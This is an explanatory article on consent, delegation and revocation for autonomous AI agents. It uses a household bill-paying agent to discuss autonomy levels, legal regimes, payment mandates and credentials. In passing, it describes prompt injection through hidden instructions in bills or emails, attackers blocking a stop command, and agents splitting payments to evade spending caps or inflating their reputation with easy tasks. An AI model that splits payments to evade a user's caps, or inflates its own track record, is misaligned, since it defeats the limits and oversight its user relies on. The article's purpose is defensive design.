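# Opt-in autonomy for AI agents compared with default restrictions on deployment

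## What is an opt-in scheme for AI agent autonomy, and what is a default restriction?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages, running code or paying bills, rather than only answering questions. An opt-in scheme keeps an agent limited until a person or organisation chooses to give it more autonomy. A default restriction is a legal rule that bars or limits an autonomous system from the start, whether or not its user would accept the risk. The two sometimes overlap, because a legislature can write a restriction that stops applying once the person concerned agrees.

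*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents and found that 24 were released or gained major new powers to act in 2024 or 2025. It also cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from the summer of 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Some of the 30 agents ask the user before they edit a file or run a command. Others, once prompted, run until the task is finished and give the user no way to intervene.

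### Agent, capability, agency and autonomy

Researchers and companies do not agree on what an agent is. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two company definitions. OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently on someone's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. A person who agrees to use "an agent" therefore has to guess some of what that means. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions at all because they could not tell how far it would go.

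A usable set of definitions comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. For them an agent is a software system, containing one or more AI models, that operates in some environment and takes actions there. Its user is whoever makes the initial request, and that may be another AI agent. They then separate three properties that people often run together:

- Capability is how well the agent performs, for instance on benchmark tasks.
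- Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. (They use "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action.) In software it depends heavily on tools: an agent that can call a calculator and nothing else has little agency.
- Autonomy is the extent to which developers have designed the agent to act without its user's involvement.

A calculator agent has low agency but high autonomy if it runs all day in the background, working through thousands of sums that nobody checks. An agent with a web browser, a code editor and access to someone's files has far more agency, but it has less autonomy than the calculator agent if it keeps stopping for feedback.

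Feng and his co-authors mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can make a very capable agent consult the user before each action, or let a mediocre one run alone on a simple, well-defined job. The idea of opting in depends on autonomy being a separate choice from skill. If an agent's freedom to act always increased with its skill, the only choice left would be whether to use it. Because a developer can change how often an agent asks without changing its skill, someone has to set its level of autonomy, and it makes sense to ask who.

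Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when someone tries to measure it. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator starts giving approvals, then advice, then more active help. The least involvement the agent needs to reach that rate determines its autonomy level. But an agent that is bad at the tasks would miss the top level even if its designers had given the user no role, so the test partly measures capability.

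### Five levels, and one household's bills

The framework defines its levels by the user's role. To show that autonomy can vary by itself, Feng and colleagues imagine an agent, keep its model, tools, computer and instructions the same, and redesign only the user's role. Their example is a research task, but household bills show the stakes more clearly.

Suppose that an agent can read a family's email, log in to the billers' websites and pay from a joint bank account. One of the two adults has told it to keep the bills paid. This month the rent, electricity and internet bills look normal, but the water bill is $240, three times the usual amount.

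**Level 1: the user as operator.** The user does the planning and the agent helps on request. To pay her water bill, she opens the company's site and has the agent fill in the form. The agent may point out that the amount looks odd and offer to find last year's bills, but it pays nothing until she tells it to. Feng and colleagues think this level suits work that needs expertise, where a mistake could have serious consequences or someone must be legally answerable.

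**At level 2, the user is a collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan for the month and the user edits it. She leaves the three routine bills to the agent and keeps the water bill, because it probably requires a phone call. They work in parallel, and she can see what the agent is doing and take over a half-finished payment at any time.

At **Level 3**, the user acts as a consultant. The agent handles the month's work and asks for her preferences, such as whether to pay the $240 now and dispute it afterwards or hold the payment and risk a late fee. She answers by message. She can pause the agent and ask it to redo a step, but she may no longer be able to take direct control.

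**Level 4: the user as approver.** The agent involves her only when it lacks a password, cannot get round a failure, or needs her sign-off for a consequential action. She can specify those actions in advance, such as any payment over $200. Her $240 water bill exceeds that limit, so the agent asks her to approve the payment, yes or no. It has already chosen what to do and only needs confirmation, whereas at level 3 it asked her an open question. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for jobs with many small decisions, but warn that a bored approver may rubber-stamp requests. They also note that an agent holding stored passwords gives attackers more to target, which is a serious concern when one of the passwords opens a bank account.

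**Level 5: the user as observer.** The agent pays the bill, and she finds out from the activity log if she reads it. Her only remaining control is an emergency off-switch, which would stop the next payment but not bring back the $240. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of level 5 outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make two exceptions, neither of which covers paying bills: closed test environments, where mistakes cannot affect the outside world, and tasks so complex that a person's interventions would make the result worse.

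The top two levels can differ less in risk than they appear to. Feng and colleagues compare two agents that try to earn money, one that can do it alone and one that needs the user to click to approve. If the user will approve, the risks are similar. An approval prompt protects the household only to the extent that the person reading it would sometimes refuse.

In March 2026 the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a joint body of four regulators, published its own five-level scale, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). It describes the system, from a merely reactive tool to an actor that needs little human input. Feng and colleagues' scale is more useful for questions of consent because it describes the job left for the person, which shows what they give up.

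Real products rarely sit at one level. Staufer and colleagues applied the scale to their 30 agents using public documents, without testing the products. They placed chat assistants mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. On business platforms, a person configures the agent at level 1 or 2, and the finished agent then often runs at level 3, 4 or 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spans levels 2 to 4, and Staufer and colleagues worry that users of such a product may not anticipate which requests will trigger real actions on the web. Four of the 30 agents act autonomously but had no documented way for a user to stop them, which would leave an observer at level 5 with no control.

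### Four regimes

The levels describe how an agent behaves but don't specify who has to agree before it moves up a level. That question has four main answers.

Under an **opt-out** regime, the agent has autonomy from the first day unless the user objects. Once the family installs the bill-payer, it pays bills without asking, and anyone who wants approval prompts must find the setting. Claude Code, a coding agent, has worked this way on several plans since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace the user's approval of each action.

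Under an **opt-in** regime, the agent asks before every payment until the user makes a grant, a single act that gives it authority with a scope, limits and a duration. For example, the user might let it pay utility bills of up to $200 each until December. European data protection law has a rule of this type. A person's express consent is one of three grounds for making a significant decision about them by automated means alone, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

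A **waiver-plus-consent** regime requires both a regulator's agreement not to enforce a rule and the user's consent. For example, if a law forbade software to move money without a person's confirmation, a banking regulator could agree not to enforce it against one named agent for a year, on conditions. A family could then let the agent move its money without confirmation, but only if it signed up. Utah has such an arrangement for AI that renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) suspends enforcement of certain licensing rules, and patients consent to take part.

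A **flat ban** applies whatever the user wants. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids licensed therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, even if the client consents. The act does allow a therapist who records or transcribes sessions to use AI for records and similar support work if the client consents in writing.

The Illinois act shows that a regime applies to an action, not to a whole product. The bill-payer could therefore fall under several regimes at once. It could be allowed to read bills unless the family objects, allowed to pay them once the family agrees, and forbidden to take out a loan when the account is empty.

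In both the opt-out and opt-in regimes, the user's choice decides the outcome, but the regimes differ in who has to act. Waiver-plus-consent and the flat ban are default restrictions in the full sense, because the user's acceptance of the risk is never enough. The European rule combines features of both approaches, since it is a legal restriction from the start but consent can lift it for the cases it covers.

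### Who does the choosing

At least four parties could be the one making the choice about an AI agent's autonomy, though the word "choice" tends to suggest one person weighing a risk to herself. These parties differ in what they know and how much they stand to lose.

The user knows her finances and how much she dislikes paperwork, but she is unlikely to know how often the agent misreads an invoice. The developer has a much better idea of that, and it also decides which setting new customers start with. However, the developer does not pay the late fee, and it may gain when people use the agent more.

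An employer or other organisation that deploys an agent often chooses its settings for people who never see them. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents and configure whether actions need approval. Approval is the default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. If an accounts department set up the bill-payer this way for supplier invoices, the clerk who would have noticed a tripled water bill might have had no say in that choice.

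A regulator can see what happens across thousands of households, including losses too rare for any one family to have experienced, but it does not know which families would gladly accept an occasional wrong payment in return for never opening a bill again.

These differences matter because consent counts only for the person who gives it. In the household above, one adult gave the agent permission, but the money belongs to both adults. If the agent misses a rent payment, the landlord goes unpaid without having agreed to the agent's use. Under European law, consent to an automated decision must come from the person it is about. That person may be a bank customer who has never used the bank's software.

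Even when the right person chooses to give an agent autonomy, she can lose control over that decision. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, has warned that people may hand over purchasing decisions in ways they can no longer easily scrutinise, according to Reed Smith. For example, a user who has not looked at her bills for two years would struggle to judge whether the agent should keep paying them.

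The comparison between opt-in schemes and default restrictions comes down to which risks a person's choice is a sufficient safeguard for. A late fee on her own account seems an easy case, and few people would want a regulator involved. The joint account is a harder case. The hardest of the three is a fault that makes the same agent send the rent to the wrong place in a million homes on the same morning, even though each owner freely agreed to use it.

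## How can consent to an autonomous agent be structured?

Someone who lets an agent act for her can set the terms of that permission. She can approve a single payment or three months of them, cap what the agent spends, and reserve some actions for herself. She can also decide whether the agent may pass its authority to other software, and she needs a way to take the permission back. Tighter terms take more of her attention but reduce the risk of a mistake she never sees.

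Suppose the household with the bill-paying agent lives in Spain, and one adult authorizes the agent to pay bills from named electricity, gas, water and internet companies for 90 days. It may pay up to 200 euros at a time and 600 euros in a calendar month. The agent must refer every other bill to her.

| Bill | Spent so far this month | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 euros, electricity | 0 euros | Agent pays | Within every limit |
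| 240 euros, water | 180 euros | Back to the user | Over 200 euros |
| 90 euros, a plumber | 180 euros | Back to the user | Payee not on the list |
| 60 euros, internet | 570 euros | Back to the user | Would bring the month to 630 euros |

Ordinary software can sort these bills by comparing names and numbers, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. The internet bill would have gone through earlier in the month, and comes back only because of what the agent has already paid.

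Even a grant this simple leaves some terms unclear, such as whether the 240-euro water bill counts towards the 600-euro cap if she approves it herself. It should if the cap is meant to keep money in the account, but not if it only limits what the agent spends without asking. How a month is counted matters too. A 90-day grant that starts on 20 January touches four calendar months, so the agent could spend 2,400 euros, when most people would expect three months' worth, or 1,800. Capping spending at 600 euros in any 30 consecutive days would hold the total to 1,800.

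### What one yes covers

The narrowest form of consent covers a single action. For example, the agent asks the user to approve each payment before making it, so the user can still stop it. This works only if the user reads the prompt. *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, a guide for the public from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), advises users to check the recipient, amount, date and attachment, because a summary can hide the essential detail. It adds that accepting every permission out of tiredness is not control.

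She could approve a plan instead. On the first of the month the agent lists the payments it expects to make, and she approves them all at once. She sees the total, which she wouldn't see in separate prompts. But plans go out of date. If the water bill arrives on the 12th at three times the expected amount, she has approved a payment to the water company but not one of that size, so the agent has to ask her again.

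Consent can also last for a single session, such as the half hour in which she and the agent switch electricity suppliers, and then lapse without her having to remember to withdraw it. This doesn't work well for bills, which fall due while she is at work. It also limits only time, so an agent with no other restriction could empty the account in half an hour.

Of these units, only a standing grant, which covers many future actions, spares her the monthly paperwork. Armesto and Kolb (2026) point out in *Toward a Science of Intent* that institutions already delegate this way, approving rules rather than every individual act. The drawback is that she agrees to payments she has not seen.

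The AEPD advises people not to give an agent permanent permission to act without asking (the "always allow" button) unless they really need to and understand how far the permission reaches. *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) omits this exception from its headline, but the household's grant depends on it. The grant ends after 90 days, and the person who made it can state its scope in a sentence.

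*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes matching an agent's permissions to the task. Agents could hold standing permissions for routine, low-stakes work that is easy to reverse. In areas such as healthcare or critical infrastructure, an agent would get access only when needed and only for the length of the task, with human approval where appropriate. The paper's main reason is the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks an agent that holds valid credentials into misusing them. The outsider has less time to do this if the credentials expire when the task ends.

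Bills don't fit neatly into this division. Tomašev and his co-authors class a financial trade as irreversible, along with deleting a database or sending an external email, and a bank transfer seems similar. Yet if the agent overpays the electricity company by 45 euros, the household loses little and will probably get a credit on the next bill. A spending cap limits the loss from a wrong payment, even though it can't make the payment reversible, and that is the better argument for letting this agent pay without asking.

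A second difficulty is that an agent could gain more freedom without its user ever having chosen to give it. The standing permissions that Tomašev and colleagues describe are defaults, and an agent would qualify for them through attributes such as a safety certificate, membership of an organisation or a high enough reputation score. For a household, that would be closer to an opt-out system.

### Scope and limits

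Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask when an online platform should have to let a user's agent into her account. They would protect only authority that is explicit, granular, specific to a task, revocable and no wider than the account holder's own rights. For authority to be explicit, the user must know which agent she is authorising, which data it will see, how long its access lasts, what it may do and which actions need separate confirmation. Permission for one task does not extend to another, so an agent allowed to compare products may not buy them, and one allowed to summarise messages may not send any.

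Most of the paper is an economic model of bargaining between users, agent providers and platforms. Zhang and Xu state that the model does not show these conditions to be the best ones, so they have to be judged on whether they are sensible. The case for task-specific permission is strong, since people can hardly agree to uses they haven't thought of. The drawback is that a helpful agent will often have to stop before the problem is solved. For example, it may find an error in a water bill without being allowed to write to the company.

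A user can define the scope of consent by listing the actions an agent may take. Such a list is precise, but agents come up with steps that nobody listed. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, therefore find it more practical to limit which resources an agent can reach. For example, an agent might be allowed to edit proposals but not budgets. This works less well for money than for documents, because a correct payment and a disastrous one both draw on the same bank account, so the user has to limit the action as well. The AEPD recommends limiting both resources and actions, by giving the agent access to one folder or calendar instead of the whole account, and by letting it read but not change or delete anything unless the user agrees.

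The bill-paying agent reads emails from strangers, sees private information and can act in the user's name, a combination the AEPD tells people to avoid. An email or PDF can contain hidden instructions to the agent, an attack known as prompt injection, and the AEPD says no measure removes the risk completely. When someone needs to combine all three capabilities, it recommends confirmation before any outside action. The household's standing grant departs from that advice, but the payee list makes this defensible. If the list fixes each payee's account number, and not just a name that anyone can print on an invoice, an attacker who fools the agent can at worst make it overpay a listed payee, such as the gas company.

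That protection depends on where the limit is enforced. If she types "only pay these four companies" into a chat, she is relying on the agent to follow an instruction that an attacker may be able to override. The AEPD says that written limits guide an agent but do not replace permissions and confirmations. Ibrahim and Li also want fixed rules in the surrounding system, because prompts alone cannot reliably stop an injection once an agent has powerful tools. So the bank or the payment software should check the payee and the amount. If the bank needs proof that she granted the permission, a signed mandate (a cryptographic record of what she authorised) could provide it.

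An agent can get around a per-payment spending limit by splitting a bill. With a 200-euro limit, for example, it could pay a 240-euro bill in two payments of 120 euros. It might do this without malice, since its task is to get bills paid and the water company might accept part payments. The monthly cap limits the damage but doesn't prevent the split, so the grant also needs a rule of one payment per invoice. Limiting the number of payments would help against a different fault, such as an agent paying the same 20-euro bill every hour.

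Tomašev and colleagues would set tight value caps for agents that have earned little trust and relax them as reputation grows, which saves attention where experience justifies it. However, they note that an agent can inflate its record by taking only easy jobs, and the household could overrate its agent for the same reason. Three months of correct payments on a fixed-price internet contract are weak evidence of how the agent will handle a disputed water bill.

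### Actions that always need a yes

A spending cap in euros won't prevent actions that are dangerous regardless of the amount involved. Zhang and Xu would require extra confirmation for irreversible financial transfers, changes to security settings, account recovery, legally binding submissions, deletion of important data, medical or legal communications, and anything that materially affects third parties. The AEPD covers a broader range of actions, recommending that users turn on confirmation, where the service offers it, for all sending, publishing, sharing, deleting, paying, signing up and accepting of terms.

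A long list brings back most of the prompts that a standing grant was meant to remove, and a user who sees dozens of them may stop reading, so the list may be less safe than it seems. The household can reasonably remove ordinary bills from the AEPD's list, but accepting terms should stay on it. Suppose the electricity company offers a small discount for direct debit and the agent accepts it to save money. The company then collects whatever it bills, and neither the 200-euro nor the 600-euro limit applies, because the agent no longer makes the payments.

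The same reasoning applies to changes to the grant itself. An agent that can add a payee or raise its own spending cap has no effective limits, so the user must confirm those changes even when they look trivial.

### Passing authority to other agents

The bill-paying agent might call on a second agent, one that specialises in complaints, to dispute the 240-euro water bill. The specialist may do the job better, but the user has never heard of it.

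Tomašev and colleagues propose narrowing authority at every step, so that an agent passing on part of a task hands over only the access that part requires. The complaints agent could read the water account and write to the company, but not access the bank. This limits the damage from a breach at the end of the chain. They also suggest "meta-permissions", rules about which permissions an agent may grant to others, because an agent can be good at its own job but a poor judge of whom to trust. In that case, an outside verifier would have to approve the transfer.

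Consent to an autonomous agent is hard to structure with current tools. Many designers of agent systems rely on OAuth, the standard behind the screens where a user lets one app use an account in another. OAuth gives the app a token that records what the user agreed to. Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, and that a chain of agents needs tokens nested inside one another. They would treat each delegation as a contract with conditions that the system checks at every request, such as an expiry time or a requirement that the agent run on secure hardware.

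Even when each helper has narrower authority than the agent that delegated to it, the helpers together can exceed that agent's limit. Suppose the bill-payer, which can spend 600 euros a month, splits its work among three helpers and allows each of them 300. Together they can spend 900. To prevent this, the helpers have to draw on one shared budget, with a single count of their total spending.

Consent to a broad permission also probably doesn't cover every narrower one. *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) ties each consent to a particular agent, action, goal and set of terms, and changing any of them makes it a different consent. On that view, the complaints agent needs separate consent, however little it can do. That seems right when the helper will see private data, since the user may care who reads her correspondence even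 if nobody can spend her money. For a helper that only converts a PDF into text on her own computer, another prompt would be a nuisance. A household that doesn't want to decide which helpers need consent can forbid its agent to delegate at all and accept that it will be less capable.

### The delegation envelope

All these limits can go into one definition. Armesto and Kolb use "delegation envelope" for the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. They begin by describing an action in more detail than everyday language does:

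a = (op, obj, content, actor, tool, t)

Here a is the action, op the operation, obj the object it affects, content the information it carries, actor whoever acts, tool the channel, and t the time. Drafting a 180-euro transfer and sending it involve the same content but different operations, so a grant may allow only the drafting.

The user's request also has to become something a system can check. Armesto and Kolb call the result a contract, K = (S, E, M, I). S sets out what she is asking for, E what evidence the agent may rely on, M what methods it may use, and I who has authority to do what. Each part supplies a test, or predicate, that is true or false of any action. The envelope contains the actions that pass all four:

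D(K) = { a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

D(K) is the envelope under contract K, and A is the set of actions available to the agent. The sign ∈ means "belongs to", the colon means "such that" and ∧ means "and". (In the original most symbols also carry a time index, because contracts and options change.) For the electricity bill, the Greek letters could stand for these tests:

- σ (sigma), for meaning: the payment settles a household bill, which is what she asked for.
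- ε (epsilon), for evidence: the amount comes from the supplier's own website and not from an email attachment.
- π (pi), for method: the agent uses the bank's normal transfer service and pays each invoice once.
- ι (iota), for authority: the payee is on the list, the amount is within the caps and the 90 days have not run out.

The agent acts alone inside the envelope and asks at the boundary. Outside the envelope, it must refer the matter to someone with authority or do nothing. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an agent that rebooks business trips, which may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200.

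The household's limits on payees, amounts and dates all belong to ι. The grant omitted any requirement about evidence. An out-of-date invoice for 180 euros would fail such a requirement but still satisfy every limit the household set.

An agent can check a cap with certainty, but it can only estimate whether an invoice is genuine. Armesto and Kolb therefore give a second version, in which an action falls inside the envelope if

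Pr[ σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) | h, K ] ≥ α(R(a))

Pr is the probability that all four tests hold. The vertical bar means "given", and h is the history of the exchange so far. R(a) is a score for how serious the action is, and α (alpha) converts that score into the confidence required. α never falls as R(a) rises, so a more serious action needs at least as much confidence as a less serious one.

Suppose the household requires 90% confidence for payments under 50 euros and 98% for payments over 150. An agent that is 95% confident pays a 30-euro internet bill but asks about a 180-euro electricity bill. If the agent is 98% sure of each of the four tests, and the possible errors are independent, it is only about 92% sure of all four (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98), so it still has to ask about the larger bill.

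The rule's weakness is that it relies on the agent's own estimate of the probability. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. An overconfident agent will meet any threshold too easily. The rule protects the household only if someone has compared the agent's stated confidence with how often it is right, or if a separate system estimates the probability.

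Checking actions one by one also misses the 60-euro internet bill, which is a problem only because of the 570 euros already paid. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition, G, on whole sequences of actions. It covers cumulative risk, the order of steps and separation of duties, such as a rule that the person who drafts a payment may not also approve it. The monthly cap, the ban on split payments and the helpers' shared budget are conditions of this kind.

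One of their results is that if a revision only makes the tests stricter, the new envelope lies entirely inside the old one. Lowering the cap from 200 euros to 150, for example, can never permit anything new, so the change can take effect at once. The result no longer holds if the agent is given a new tool, because that adds actions to A. A sensible scheme would let users tighten the tests with one tap and treat any loosening as a fresh decision. Under Apeiron and her co-authors' rule, any change makes a new consent, whether it tightens or loosens the tests, although they leave open whether every new consent needs a new negotiation.

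Armesto and Kolb offer the envelope as a framework and report no experiments with it. Both are executives at a company that builds related tools. They concede that "authorised" means only that the rules in force allow an action, so a bad rule can authorise a bad action.

### How a grant ends

A time limit ends permissions that people have forgotten they granted. It can also interrupt tasks the user still wants done. If a permission lasts 90 days, for example, a bill due on day 91 will go unpaid unless somebody renews in time. A user who renews out of habit gains little from the limit. The AEPD recommends reviewing everything an agent can reach periodically, and again whenever the agent gains new functions. Tying renewal to such changes means that users are asked to renew when there is something new to consider.

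Without an expiry condition, consent simply continues. Apeiron and colleagues give the example of a parent who lets a child drive the car and then goes to sleep. The permission still holds, since nobody has withdrawn it. In their model a consent is always in one of seven states. It begins as *negotiating* and becomes *deferred* if the parties cannot agree or *active* if they do. An active consent then ends in one of four ways:

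- *Unrealised*: the expiry condition arrives before the agent has acted.
- *Honoured*: the agent has kept all the terms and achieved the stated goal.
- *Violated*: someone has broken at least one term.
- *Renegotiate*: one side has withdrawn.

Under the terms of consent, the user authorises an action and the agent commits itself to a goal. If the agent pays the water company 80 euros but quotes the wrong customer number, the bill stays open. The agent has then violated the consent, even though it stayed within every limit.

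The model suits single tasks better than standing permission. Once the agent had paid the first bill correctly, the consent would count as honoured and end, so 90 days of payments would need either a separate consent for each bill or a more complex goal. Apeiron and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that every resource has exactly one owner, so the model does not cover whether one holder of a joint bank account can consent for both.

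Withdrawing consent has to be an act that the other side can observe, because an agent cannot respect a user's change of mind that it hasn't detected. In one case, a person withdraws by editing a preference on a settings page. The agent's side may also withdraw.

Now suppose that the bill-payer's user revokes the grant on day 40. Zhang and Xu say that revocation should cancel the agent's credentials, stop pending actions and trigger any duty to delete data, while leaving the user's own account open. For this household that means:

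- The 180-euro electricity payment has already gone through. Revocation cannot recall it.
- A 45-euro internet payment is scheduled for tomorrow. The agent's system must cancel it, even though it was within the grant when the agent set it up.
- An approval prompt for the 240-euro water bill is still on her phone. It must lapse, or an absent-minded tap next week would put the agent back to work.
- The complaints agent has access to the water account. That access must end too. Tomašev and colleagues want revocation to cancel permissions along the whole chain, and they would trigger it automatically if an agent's reputation drops suddenly or a monitoring system flags suspicious behaviour.
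- The agent's logins to the bank and the billers must stop working. Hers must not.
- The agent's provider still holds copies of her invoices. The AEPD warns that deleting a chat, deleting a memory and disconnecting an app have different effects, and that she must approach outside services separately about the data they keep.

If the agent stops suddenly, the user has to pay tomorrow's internet bill herself, and she may not know it exists. A good scheme would give her a list of unpaid bills and their due dates as soon as consent is revoked. This matters more when revocation can be triggered automatically, since a false alarm could halt the payments while she is on holiday.

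*AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the AEPD's last recommendation is to learn how to halt an agent and withdraw its access before the need arises. Staufer and colleagues found that some products don't document how to do this. A stop button in the agent's own app may not be enough, because an attacker who has taken control of the agent may be able to block the order to stop. The user therefore also needs to be able to cut off the agent's access at the bank.

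## How can others check what a person has consented to?

When the bill-paying agent contacts the water company, the company sees only a message from a piece of software with a customer's name on it. The customer gave her permission somewhere else, on another day. Before the company or her bank can rely on that permission, it has to establish four things:

- that a real person agreed, and had the right to
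- what the grant covers
- that the grant is still in force
- that the agent is staying within it.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. Her signature may be genuine on a grant that she cancelled last week, and a valid grant to pay utility bills doesn't let the agent pay a plumber. An agent that has only her card number has shown none of the four.

### A signed mandate, step by step

A signed mandate records what the user has authorised and carries a digital signature. The signer's device creates the signature with a secret key it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key was used to sign this exact text. If someone later changes an amount in the mandate from 200 euros to 2,000, the check fails.

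One scheme of this kind is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google designed it and then gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords, according to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money.

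Either kind of mandate can be closed, authorising one exact purchase, or open, setting limits for future purchases. A user who is present signs closed mandates herself. If she will be absent, she signs open mandates in advance, and the agent signs the closed ones when it finds something to buy.

AP2's initial version supports cards and leaves real-time bank transfers for later, so suppose that the household's four utility companies accept cards. The grant would then work as follows:

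1. The agent drafts open mandates that name the four companies and set a limit of 200 euros per payment.
2. A "trusted surface" shows her the draft. This is a screen that runs on ordinary code, with no AI model involved. She confirms with her fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface signs the mandates. They include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. She can now leave.
4. An electricity bill for 180 euros arrives. The company's system signs a record of the bill, and the agent signs closed mandates for exactly that amount.
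5. The agent sends its open and closed payment mandates to the "credential provider", the company that holds her card details. The provider checks the signatures, the expiry date and the limits, and only then releases a payment token.
6. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandates to the electricity company. The company checks that they match the bill it issued and that her list includes it. Its payment processor confirms that the token is for this bill.
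7. The company and the processor return signed receipts.

All of these checks have to run in ordinary, predictable code. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so it treats every AI model, including the user's own agent, as a potential attacker.

The household's other terms are harder to express in AP2. Normally an agent may present another open mandate only if the last one was refused, which stops it from buying the same thing twice. For regular bills, the user has to add a recurrence rule, which can also limit the number of payments. She can also add a budget, but AP2 defines it as a total for the whole mandate and doesn't reset it each month. To cap spending at 600 euros per calendar month, she would need a separate mandate for each month. A 90-day grant that starts on 20 January would need four, which she could sign in one sitting.

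One mandate per company would be simpler to read. Each would allow one payment a month of up to 200 euros, but the four together would allow 800 euros a month, because separate mandates don't share a budget.

No open mandate covers the 240-euro water bill, so the agent must ask her to approve that exact bill. A merchant or credential provider can also ask for her approval when it cannot tell whether a purchase satisfies her limits. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a checker to treat any type of limit it doesn't recognise as failed. This will block some legitimate payments, but otherwise companies with old software would ignore her newest restrictions.

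The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute. If she denies authorising the electricity payment, the company can produce the terms that carry her signature and the bill the agent matched to them. AP2 does not specify who would bear the loss, how long anyone must keep the records or how to handle the dispute.

### Who vouches for the person?

A signature shows only that somebody used a key, so a merchant still needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to this customer and that she agreed before anyone used it to sign.

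AP2 allows two arrangements. In the first, an outside issuer that the merchant trusts, such as the user's bank, gives the user a credential in advance, which they use to sign mandates for any agent they choose. In the second, the company behind the agent obtains the user's consent on its own screen and signs with its own key. The second is easier to set up, but every merchant has to decide whether to trust each agent company, and the company attesting to the user's consent gains when people delegate more. The outside issuer seems preferable for anything larger than a household bill.

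Both arrangements depend on the screen where the user approves the terms. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, assumes that this "trusted surface" shows the terms accurately and records the user's real decision. If a faulty screen displayed 20 euros but signed for 200, every later check would still pass.

In the European Union, the outside issuer could work through the eIDAS 2 regulation's digital identity wallet, an app for official credentials. The wallet can hold attestations, which are signed statements about a person that others can verify. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) gives the example of an attestation that X may spend up to 100 euros on behalf of Y. Nobody in the EU may reject such a statement merely because it is electronic, and some kinds carry the same legal weight as paper.

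The wallet also connects to the law of agency, under which a representative can bind someone only within the powers that person gave. If the household's agent signs a two-year contract when its attestation covers only bills, she is generally not bound. The exception is apparent authority, which applies when the other side had good reason to think the agent was entitled to act. A merchant that can look up the limits in seconds would presumably find it harder to argue this.

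### Credentials that agents can pass on

An attestation of this kind is one form of delegation credential, a portable document that ties an agent to the person it acts for and the powers it has. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) describe an issuer who signs a claim, a holder who keeps it, and a verifier who asks to see it. They propose credentials that expire and tie each agent's actions to a responsible human. The credentials would also record a fingerprint of the underlying model, because a developer could otherwise swap in a different model after the user had agreed.

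Credentials matter most when one agent hires another. AP2's current version excludes that case, so the household's bill-payer could not use it to pass a mandate to the complaints agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes other researchers' attempts to handle this case with tokens to which each holder can add restrictions before passing them on. A holder cannot remove an earlier restriction without breaking the cryptography, so a hired agent never gets more power than the agent that hired it.

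A budget that several helpers share still needs a running total. Zhou and Zhang cite Bounded Agents, a system that tracks budgets and past actions across a session, but its guarantee holds only if it decides on requests one at a time. Otherwise, two helpers whose requests went through at the same instant could both spend the last 100 euros.

Engineers have also begun to draft common formats. *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, divides a credential into three blocks that set out the agent's mandate, the constraints that apply and how long the authorisation lasts. A verifier could read the scope and expiry date from the credential, but could not tell from the expiry date alone whether the user had changed her mind.

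### Why is permission hard to take back?

Suppose the agent has asked a payment service to reserve 45 euros for the internet company and send it tomorrow. Tonight the user revokes the grant. The agent's app correctly reports that it has cancelled the task, the bank cancels the agent's token, and the program stops running. The payment still goes out in the morning because the service accepted the job before the user revoked the grant and does not check the token again.

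*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses an example to show why none of the usual signals proves that an agent's authority has ended. Common agent protocols treat cancellation as a request. Cancelling a token removes one means of access, but the agent may already have used the token to create other credentials, scheduled jobs or queued messages.

Shutting down every helper when one person revokes permission would go too far. Suppose both adults in the household have separately authorised the same complaints agent. If she revoked her permission and that disabled the agent, he would lose a service he still wants. But if the agent kept running as before, it might use his permission to continue her dispute.

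Zhu and Wang's proposal has four parts:

- A central record retires her grant, so that nobody can issue new authority under it.
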